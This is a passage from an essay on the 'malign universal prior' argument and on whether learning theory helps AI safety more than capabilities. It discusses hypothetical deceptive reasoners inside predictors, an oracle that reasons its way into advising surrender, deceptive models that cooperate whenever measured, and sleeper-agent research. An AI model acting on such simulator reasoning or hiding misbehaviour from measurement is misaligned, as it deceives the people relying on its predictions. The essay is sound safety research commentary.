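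Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns hostile need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because nobody has to write the change into it. The program contains the laws and starting state of a world and a rule for reading the output, and the world's inhabitants decide when to mislead.

### Counting the bits

Xu estimates that specifying the Game of Life takes 6 bytes in the most favourable language and up to 96 in others. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid and 2 for the rule that reads the output, for a total of 16, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. He compares this with the observations that would establish that someone is using the prior for an important decision, which come to at least a megabyte. But the same observations are available to direct hypotheses about our own world, so their size favours neither kind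 of hypothesis. No one has shown that such a small pattern leads to intelligent life.

A fairer comparison appears in Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Wyeth calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria, and quotes a calculation by Wei Dai that assumes both have the same laws. The program lengths are then roughly

direct: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's starting state) + K(location of the data)

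simulated: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting state) + K(location of the simulation).

The terms for the laws cancel, so the result depends on the other terms. The direct program has to pick out one sensor on one planet from all the stars and dust in its universe. Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only decision makers, so their choice of what to simulate already rules out most of the alternatives. Xu guesses that they would concentrate on between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and on one decision in a thousand, which would save 30 to 40 bits. Running a trillion simulations instead of one adds nothing, because specifying one of them takes about 40 bits, which cancels the factor of a trillion.

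*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* tries to give a complete account. Its author estimates how many bits each step requires, and gives each estimate a range that has a 50% chance of containing the number they would reach after another hour's thought.

| What the program must specify | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet produced any output | 18 | 10–30 |
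| They guess correctly how the program reads its output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate data behind important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to mislead | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the hostile route | 96 | |
| A direct program that looks for important decisions | 30 | 18–100 |

Both routes also have to pick out the particular data, which takes the same number of bits for each. On these figures, the direct program leads by 66 bits, a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁹. The author later lowered the 40-bit figure to 25, which still leaves a lead of 51 bits.

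Christiano replies that any program able to search many worlds for important decisions could more easily search for a signal that reasoners produce on purpose. This search would replace the first three items in the table. If the two decisions still take 20 bits, the hostile route is shorter only when the search takes fewer than 10. But if only beings trying to influence predictors would produce the signal, finding it also accounts for most of the bits in those decisions, and the search could take nearly 30 bits with the hostile route still shorter.

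The two sides also disagree about the third item. One objection, from the same source as the estimates, is that reasoners who understand their own physics would still not know how the program reads its output. If a machine had 80 output instructions with three equally likely settings each, they would have to guess among 3⁸⁰ possibilities, which takes 127 bits. Christiano answers that the same problem arises with an ordinary camera, which nobody built to be easy to read. A civilisation could use many plausible channels at once, such as the highest-energy events in its universe or patterns made of star-sized clumps of matter.

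Christiano's answer makes the hostile route more plausible, but we cannot tell from these numbers which route is shorter. The range for the third item alone spans 132 bits, twice the direct program's lead, and changing the reference machine could reverse that lead.

### What the regret bound still guarantees

Suppose a hostile program has 1,024 times the weight of an honest one. When the hostile program first predicts a false symbol, Solomonoff induction predicts it too and loses about 10 bits. The data then contradict the hostile program, which rules it out. Other hostile programs may cause errors later, but the total loss can never exceed the length of the honest program. This regret bound does not protect someone who makes an irreversible decision based on a single false prediction.

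Wyeth adds that the simulation hypothesis has to specify when the simulators intervene. Fewer than 2,048 moments can be described in ten bits or less, which is about 0.2% of the first million. Easily described moments therefore become rare as time passes, and a predictor should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth concedes that this could take many years.

### Would such reasoners bother?

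Christiano points out that even a weak interest may be enough. If a civilisation decides at random whether to attempt such influence, with a 1% probability of doing so, the hostile hypothesis loses only about 7 bits. The writer who made the bit estimates objects that sensible agents don't turn a weak interest into a small chance of pursuing nothing else. Christiano says he is most uncertain about motivation.

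Rival civilisations might also cancel each other out. Xu replies that the simplest civilisation may have most of the weight, or that a hundred equal ones could each act with a probability of 1%. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) objects in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* that if the reasoners also use such priors to work out which universe they are in, they would be spending resources to create a danger they also face. Xu notes that people could choose their reference machine using unpredictable details of history. Reasoners who could not reconstruct those details would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain by concentrating on favourable machines.

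The premise about motivation seems the weakest, because it requires knowing the values of beings we know almost nothing about. Wyeth accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

### Does limited computation remove the problem?

The reasoners live in a world that a computer can simulate, so they can't compute the universal prior or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. According to nostalgebraist, they could only study users of some computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs and give very little weight to any that must simulate a whole universe. If the reasoners simulate someone who is simulating them, each level also runs more slowly than the one above it. By the time they find the moment when someone reads their output, that moment is already in their past.

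One reply in the discussion is that rough knowledge may be enough. A chess program can play well even if it models both players' moves as random beyond the first several. nostalgebraist responds that small errors sometimes change a result completely. Engineers who ignore the thin layer of air next to a wing get the forces on the wing wrong, even though that layer takes up almost no space. Showing which comparison is better would require a mathematical model of the reasoners and the predictor.

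A penalty on running time counts heavily against the hostile route. One variant of the speed prior proposed by Schmidhuber (2002) adds a one-bit penalty for each doubling of running time, so a world that runs for 2²⁰⁰ steps incurs an extra 200 bits, more than any estimate in the table. The prior also penalizes direct simulation of our universe, so it would probably favor a quick approximate predictor. Xu reports Hubinger's warning that a fast program might work by searching for a second program. Ensuring that the second program is also fast would slow the search, so even the fastest solution overall could leave the second program time for unwanted reasoning.

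### What the argument would need from networks

No ordinary network can simulate a world from its first moment until intelligent life appears. A transformer with 100 layers performs about 100 sequential steps per symbol, or about 100 million if it writes a million symbols of intermediate reasoning. If the simulation needs more steps than that, it has no weight in the function prior and training cannot find it.

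Christiano's original argument would therefore need a very strong version of the in-context claim, in which a trained transformer favours short explanations of what it reads, however long they take to run. The function-prior claim could support the argument only for looped networks with enormous amounts of time and memory. If those networks learned by gradient descent, the training claim would also have to hold.

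Matolcsi's argument in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) does not require literal simulation. He imagines people asking a superintelligent oracle whether their president will later approve of going to war with aliens. The oracle reasons that pivotal moments take little compute to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation. It then works out what typical simulators would want. If it concludes that they favour the aliens, it expects them to make the president approve only if it advises surrender, so it advises surrender.

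Matolcsi argues that the people asked the oracle the wrong question, because they asked for a probability when they cared about consequences. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, but the real one affects a trillion times as many resources as each simulated one. The oracle is then almost certainly in a simulation, yet the real decision matters a million times as much as all the simulated ones combined.

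A commenter on Xu's post argues that the danger extends to neural networks. In the commenter's view, the danger requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the system's own observations, and enough intelligence to reason about possible simulators. These conditions are much weaker than a universal prior, and a capable language model might meet them in context. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post replies that such a model probably wouldn't accept the argument naively, since people can understand it without acting on it. Matolcsi expects the argument to matter little in practice in the near future.

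### Better priors and indirect predictions

Xu mentions that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks. This version starts from the observation that a learner with a poor prior can sometimes do better by first finding a reasoner with a better one, and it does not require other universes.

Suppose the correct explanation of some data takes 1,000 bits under the learner's prior, but only 500 bits under the prior of a general reasoner that takes 300 bits to specify. Specifying the reasoner and then the explanation takes 800 bits, so this route starts with 2²⁰⁰ times as much weight as the direct one. A universal prior's dominance over computable priors does not prevent this, because the universal prior matches better ones by including the programs that compute them.

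A reasoner that immediately rejects worlds in which nobody could make observations might have a better prior for that reason. Wyeth came to take the malign-prior argument more seriously on similar grounds, because Solomonoff induction does not expect to be part of the world it predicts.

Christiano worries that the reasoner may have its own goals and stop predicting accurately when doing so serves those goals, which would be a form of deceptive alignment. He considers this a serious obstacle in theory but is unsure how much it matters in practice. His concern depends on a weaker version of the training claim, that training favors an indirect solution when it is simpler. The network's prior does not have to be universal, but gradient descent has to be able to find the reasoner.

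His proposed remedy is to give the original system such a good prior that a reasoner inside it has no advantage. The system would learn a text Z containing background knowledge, such as rules of logic, facts and advice on extending trends. People would judge how plausible Z is and how likely each answer y is for an input x if Z is true. Neural networks would learn to imitate both judgements, and developers would search for the Z that maximises

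log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z).

With base-2 logarithms, a text whose prior is 20 bits worse becomes the better choice after 200 examples if it reduces the loss by an average of 0.1 bits per example. People would then use the best text to answer a sample of the new questions, and a network would learn from their answers. This way, no network has to extend patterns from the old data to the new data by itself. But people can only assess fairly short texts, so longer ones would require help from AI systems, such as debates between them. The networks that imitate people's judgements could still acquire goals of their own.

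### Acting only when hypotheses agree

Another approach accepts that some hypotheses may be hostile and limits what they can do. Michael Cohen and colleagues designed a Bayesian learner that imitates a human by keeping many models of how the human acts. It takes each action with the lowest probability any leading model assigns to it, and asks the human with the remaining probability. Suppose there are three leading models, which assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to braking and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 to continuing. The learner then brakes with probability 0.1, continues with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.8. As long as an accurate model of the human is among the leaders, a hostile model can't make the learner more likely to take any action than the human would be.

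However, the accurate model must stay among the models with the highest weights. If the learner keeps only models with at least 1% of the top model's weight, it drops an accurate model that is 10 bits behind. If hostile models lead by 50 bits, the learner has to keep an enormous range of models to retain the accurate one, and it may ask for help at nearly every step until the human's answers eliminate the bad ones. The commenter who extended the danger to neural networks describes the same dilemma for any system that pauses when its hypotheses conflict.

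Hubinger objects to relying on this method because developers don't train AI systems by Bayesian updating over many models. They use gradient descent, which takes far less compute but produces a single network and has no comparable limit on errors. A defender suggests training several networks from different random starts and treating them as the leading models. Hubinger replies that networks from the same training process tend to be highly correlated. Attri and Guth similarly found that twenty networks trained on the same correct labels largely agreed on new images. If training tends to produce deceptive models, all of the networks could agree on the same harmful action, and the system would never ask for help. An accurate model somewhere in the space of weights doesn't help if no training run finds it.

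## The cost of this theory to alignment researchers

Finding out how closely training follows a universal prior would take mathematicians and experimenters years that they could spend on other safety work. The argument that the theory is not worth this time has four premises. Theory advances more slowly than AI. It may help developers build more capable systems before it helps them build safer ones. A theory of how well networks generalise on average may reveal nothing about the goals of a particular model. And experiments on trained models may answer the practical questions sooner.

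Most of the replies come from people who work on singular learning theory, which measures simplicity by the learning coefficient instead of program length. Murfet said on the AXRP podcast that it is simply wrong to think Bayesian learning prefers short descriptions, since it can favour longer solutions that tolerate errors. He speculates that this is why some language models have backup attention heads, which compensate when another head fails. A good argument for learning theory in general therefore does not necessarily support work on the universal prior.

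### Steam engines and safety valves

Ten years after Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to memorise random labels, researchers still disagree about why the same network generalises when the labels are correct. In that time, developers have gone from classifying small photographs to building language models that help write proofs. Singular learning theory is over twenty years old, and Murfet says hardly anyone outside Watanabe's circle has studied its account of learning in depth. Bushnaq's attempt to connect networks with Solomonoff induction still lacks a proof of its central step.

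Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, defends slow theoretical work with an example from the Industrial Revolution. In 1817, the boiler of a steam packet exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary select committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron instead of cast iron, and asked for long-term research into how engines would behave as pressures and temperatures rose. Hoogland estimates that thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases followed two to five decades later. He compares today's tests for dangerous capabilities to the pressure tests, and guardrails to the valves. Scaling laws predict that larger models will perform better overall, but they are much worse at predicting any particular ability. He thinks AI needs a deeper theory for the same reason that steam engines did.

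The history fits the critics' case at least as well as his. The committee's practical advice didn't depend on a theory of heat, which came decades after the explosion. A comparable theory of learning could arrive in time if AI developers have thirty years before their systems become dangerous, but if they have five, most of the protection will have to come from practical safeguards, the equivalent of safety valves.

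Murfet replies that an experimental programme produces insight roughly in proportion to the work put into it, whereas a theoretical one may produce little for years and then explain many things at once. He adds that very few people work on singular learning theory relative to what there is to do, so its past pace may understate what a larger effort could achieve. Both points are reasonable, but they make it harder to predict when the theory will become useful and don't bring that date forward.

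### Would capabilities benefit first?

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a science of AI would make systems more powerful long before it made them safe. He expects the inside of a language model to be a tangle of coincidences and hacks. Anyone who understood it well enough to give the model a chosen goal would also see where it is inefficient or makes avoidable errors, and he guesses that these flaws are easier to spot than a misdirected goal. Alignment research would then always lag behind capabilities, because each advance in understanding would also give someone a few new ways to improve capabilities.

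Hoogland's own description of alignment strengthens this worry. He points out that next-token prediction gives a model its capabilities when the data is internet text, and counts as safety training when the data is examples of good behaviour. Reinforcement learning produces reasoning models when an automatic checker marks the answers, and better-behaved assistants when the reward comes from human preferences. If these methods differ mainly in their data, a theory of how data shapes models will help anyone with data to train a model, whatever their goal.

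Work on universal induction has so far followed the order that Soares predicts. Cowsik and colleagues used the idea of training on random programs to develop a better way to train predictors. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that builders of general-purpose AI could aim to approach their regret bound, which is a capabilities goal. They also say that models of ideal agents, such as AIXI, can help identify safety risks before they occur, but the contribution to capabilities is more concrete. That contribution is still small, because Cowsik and colleagues worked only with small networks.

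Murfet argued in May 2024 that developers have needed essentially no theory to make AI more capable, whereas alignment may be impossible without it. If so, a little more theory will hardly speed up AI development. The danger would come if progress stalled because current networks could not represent some kind of reasoning. Developers might then need a theory of learning to design better networks, and Murfet says he would have to reconsider. He remains very uncertain and has no systematic method for weighing how much the theory would help alignment against how much it would help capabilities.

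His interviewer, Daniel Filan, reduces the problem to whether a lack of theory is holding back alignment, capabilities, both or neither. Theory is clearly worth having if the lack of it holds back only alignment, and does harm if the lack holds back only capabilities. In the other two cases, the answer depends on which field would gain faster.

A commenter on Soares's post suggests that safety work sometimes has to wait for capabilities, and uses the Wright brothers as an example. According to the commenter, the brothers worked hard on building better gliders, and solved the control problem quickly once they had one that flew well enough. Some people instead cite them as engineers who solved steering before they worried about power.

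Even if Soares is right, his argument does not favour experiments over theory. He applies it to interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a trained model) and to the use of AI systems as alignment researchers. He also thinks we are unlikely to align AI that is smarter than people without a science of how such systems work. His preferred solution is to stop developing more capable AI. His fallback is to make AI a science again, which he thinks would work only if something kept people from using that science to cause a catastrophe first.

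### What researchers can use now

The most practical tools that Hoogland describes predict how a change in the training data would change a model. A Bayesian influence function estimates how giving one training example more weight would affect the model's loss on another. Researchers sample many settings of the weights close to the trained ones and record the loss on both examples at each setting. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, training more on the first example should also lower the loss on the second. In the Bayesian idealisation, the rule is

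change in expected loss on j ≈ −h × Cov(loss on i, loss on j),

where h is the extra weight on example i and Cov is the covariance across the sampled settings. With a covariance of 0.02, counting example i twice instead of once (h = 1) should lower the loss on example j by about 0.02.

A susceptibility extends this to other properties of a model and other small changes in the data. Hoogland reports that one analysis of susceptibilities separated the attention heads that copy repeated patterns from the other heads in a language model. He also believes Bayesian influence functions match or beat every other method at predicting what happens when a model is retrained on altered data. These are his group's assessments of its own tools.

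| Tool | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compression bounds, which Wilson reviews | A guaranteed maximum for a trained network's average error | Covers only inputs from the same source as the training data |
| Epiplexity, from Finzi and colleagues | A comparison of how much structure different datasets contain | Does not guarantee success on any particular task |
| Self-play pretraining, from Cowsik and colleagues | A way to train a predictor without human data | Improves capabilities, and only in small networks so far |
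| Bayesian influence functions, from Hoogland and his colleagues | A forecast of how altered data would change a model | Assumes that training resembles Bayesian learning |
| Susceptibilities, from the same group | A link between parts of a model and kinds of text | Hoogland's examples identify circuits, not goals |

The bounds, epiplexity and self-play pretraining all draw on the idea of short descriptions, but none of them examines a model's goals. The tools for studying the internals of individual models come from singular learning theory, and their foundations are incomplete. Murfet says it is a mystery why the standard sampling method estimates learning coefficients accurately even in deep linear networks, a simplified type of network for which theorists know the true values.

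Researchers have also used the learning coefficient to divide the training of small language models, with about three million weights, into four or five stages that mostly do not show up in the loss. Murfet does not know whether the same happens in very large models. Hoogland hopes developers will eventually be able to start from the properties they want in a model and work out which training data will produce them, much as materials scientists sometimes design a new material from the properties it should have. He calls this patterning. The work he describes so far is a simple experiment in which a colleague changed the training data to try to remove one feature from a model.

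### From average error to a model's goals

A guarantee about average error does not rule out dangerous exceptions, like the classifier's failure whenever a photograph contains a blue square. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, raises the same problem for methods that prove an AI system is honest in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in a million and the system gives ten million answers a day, the proof allows ten dishonest answers a day and does not limit how much harm each can do.

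Susceptibilities concern a particular model, so they avoid part of this objection, but they describe only the effect of small changes. Suppose that raising the share of computer code in the training data by one percentage point raises the rate of some bad behaviour from 2.0% to 2.1%. A straight-line forecast for a ten-point rise is 3.0%, which will be wrong if the behaviour suddenly becomes common before then. Forecasting is even harder for a deceptive model. If it cooperates on every input that researchers measure, and still does so after each small change in the data, its measured rate of misbehaviour and its susceptibility are both zero. Hoogland suggests that more terms in the approximation might cover larger changes, and that with luck only a few may be needed.

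He also hopes to infer the algorithm a network has learned from the geometry of the loss around its weights, though this is a hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote a warning from Watanabe that the weights of such models have no unique role, so inspecting them cannot establish whether the model learned what its designer intended. The UK agenda calls for a "deceptive-goal indicator", a measurable quantity that would rise when a model hides an objective of its own. The institute knows of no prior work on this question.

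Soares adds that even a good theory of how AI systems think would face its most important test outside the laboratory. He imagines testing a future dictator, Bob, by making him mock dictator of a town whose residents can still beat him up. Bob's restraint there is weak evidence of what he will do once he commands an army. Researchers might use a theory to simulate the real opportunity convincingly, but they would be relying on the same theory to judge whether the simulation was close enough. The theory could fail under new conditions, as Newtonian mechanics does at speeds close to that of light, despite centuries of excellent predictions. Small anomalies in Mercury's orbit were among the few signs that Newtonian mechanics was flawed.

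The premise about goals is therefore largely correct for existing tools, but theory could have a more modest use in comparing training methods. Insurers use mortality tables to help set prices even though they cannot tell when a particular customer will die. Similarly, if a theory showed that one training method produced deceptive models in one run out of ten and another in one out of ten thousand, developers would know which to choose without having to read any model's goals.

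### Experiments without a theory

Direct experiments have already answered some questions that a theory of inductive bias is supposed to address, and developers can use the findings immediately. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment through such experiments, and Das and colleagues found which training methods remove the influence of large starting weights.

Theory may still have helped prompt such experiments. Murfet thinks Christiano's and Hubinger's arguments about simplicity leave a big gap between idealised programs and real training, but gave good reasons to look for evidence. He cites Hubinger's later work on sleeper agents, which are language models that researchers deliberately train to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears. In this case, an informal argument was enough to suggest a useful experiment without anyone first proving a theorem.

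Experiments also have limits. Detecting a rare outcome can take hundreds of training runs, and no developer can afford to train its largest model that many times. Researchers can use smaller models, but then they need a reason to believe the large one will behave the same way. They also cannot safely give a powerful system a real opportunity to seize control.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that theory is necessary because developers shape a model's behaviour almost entirely through its training data. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry, where engineers control the ingredients and conditions and know what substance will result. AI engineers can predict a model's test loss but not its other properties. To the objection that a deep understanding of how data shapes behaviour may be unnecessary, they reply that shallow, empirical knowledge was not enough to make earlier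 dangerous technologies safe. To the objection that such an understanding may be out of reach, they reply that people may have to solve the problem even if it is hard.

"Necessary" is too strong as a general claim. Developers can fix the coin game by moving the coin, because they can run the agent again and watch where it goes. Trial and error works whenever developers can see a failure and tolerate its consequences. The argument of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues is much stronger for failures that would first appear after deployment, when it might be too late to change the data.

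Soares also argues that theory would help the people who have to judge safety claims. One company may tell regulators that its model rarely uses bad language, another that its model failed a test of its ability to deceive, and a third that its model behaves submissively. Soares doubts that regulators could tell from experimental results alone which of these claims, if any, justified building a more powerful system. They would have a better chance if several scientific teams had competing theories and had demonstrated their understanding, for example by predicting a model's strange failures or by writing programs by hand for tasks that previously only a trained network could do.

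### Who pays for it

Public bodies have already accepted some of the case for theory. The UK agenda covers eight areas, from training dynamics to agent foundations (the theory of what an ideal agent should believe and do). It argues that developers without a theory of training are building general AI by trial and error and hoping for a good result. Such a theory might let them forecast that a planned run was likely to produce a scheming model, so they could change the plan before spending the money.

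Many of UK AISI's questions are partly experimental. It wants to know which optimisers and architectures make training more likely to produce helpful or deceptive behaviour, how much a model's final behaviour depends on the order of its training data, and how quickly a model loses the effects of safety training when developers train it further. Researchers could make progress on all of these without settling whether networks have a universal prior.

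The agenda aims to improve on Solomonoff's theory. The guarantees are meant to apply to systems that can run on the largest existing computers, "rather than to theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors". One proposed project is to find a computable prior that favours simple hypotheses and lets a learner plan in a reasonable number of steps. Another is to extend the definition of simplicity beyond Kolmogorov's and Solomonoff's work so that it applies to neural networks.

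AI safety funders have nonetheless supported work on the idealised theory. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge funding from the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and from the AI Security Institute through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. They list no amounts, so the acknowledgement is evidence that safety funders consider the subject relevant, but not that they spend a large share of their budgets on it.

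### When language models help with the proofs

Theoretical work may take less effort as AI gets better at mathematics. Musat used language models to help with his proofs and to look for possible problems in the paper.

Finding proofs faster speeds up only part of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that a result takes ten months, with six spent finding the proof and four spent choosing the question, checking the answer and relating it to real networks. Even if AI reduced the six months to nothing, the work would go only two and a half times as fast. Proof assistants, which are programs that verify each step of a formal argument, could shorten the checking, and might have caught the mistakes in Bushnaq's first sketch sooner. But they cannot verify that a theorem's assumptions describe the networks people train.

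Musat's theorem covers only ideal optima, and a language model could help prove many more theorems of that kind without bringing anyone closer to knowing what gradient descent finds. Language models will save researchers the most work where they already know which theorem they need, as with Bushnaq's second conjecture.

The prospect of cheap proofs is also a reason to wait. Murfet says he lost some of his motivation for pure mathematics when he came to believe that future AI systems might do the same work in twenty seconds for five cents' worth of electricity. By the same reasoning, funders could pay for experiments now and theorems later. Waiting would be a mistake if the theory were needed before such systems existed, or if it took years to learn which theorems to ask for. Another difficulty, according to Soares, is that AI systems will be able to help with capabilities long before they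 can help with alignment.

### A worked comparison

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how the premises interact. In this example, a funder can pay for either one theoretical project or one programme of direct experiments, and values each by its chance of preventing a serious AI failure.

Suppose that the available experiments could reveal 70% of the possible failures in advance. Suppose also that they have a 90% chance of finishing in time and, if they do, a 2% chance of preventing a failure that they could reveal. Their value is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 2%, or 1.26%. For the theory, suppose a 20% chance of being ready in time and, if it is, a 5% chance of preventing a failure of any kind. That gives 1%, from which we subtract a 0.2% chance that the theory causes a failure by speeding up capabilities. We subtract this in full, even if the theory is never finished, because Soares expects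 capability gains to come first. The theory's net value is 0.8%.

| Change to the assumptions | Theory | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80% | 1.26% |
| Theory has no effect on capabilities | 1.00% | 1.26% |
| Experiments miss 60% of failures | 0.80% | 0.72% |
| Theory has a 40% chance of being ready in time | 1.80% | 1.26% |
| Theory has a 2% chance of being ready in time | −0.10% | 1.26% |
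| AI help doubles the theory's chance of being ready and the experiments' chance of preventing a failure | 1.80% | 2.52% |

The comparison depends most on the assumed probability that a working theory will be ready in time. The theory ranks above the experiments if that probability exceeds about 29%, and does net harm if it is below 4%. Removing the effect on capabilities does not change the ranking, while doubling the share of failures that experiments miss narrowly reverses it. AI assistance strengthens the case for the theory only if it speeds up theory more than experiments.

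The 5% chance that a finished theory would prevent a failure matters as much as the chance that it is ready in time, because the calculation multiplies the two. The 5% figure is based on the assumption that the theory could reveal something about a model's goals, or at least about which training methods tend to produce bad ones. If a finished theory only predicted average error, and its chance of preventing a failure were 0.5%, its net value would again be −0.10%, even with a 20% chance of being ready.

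The comparison also applies only to the next project, not to the whole field. If many teams already run similar experiments, another might have only a 1% chance of preventing a failure that it could reveal. Its value would then fall to 0.63%, and the theory would be the better choice even on the original assumptions. A funder could therefore reasonably support a few theorists while spending most of the budget on experiments.
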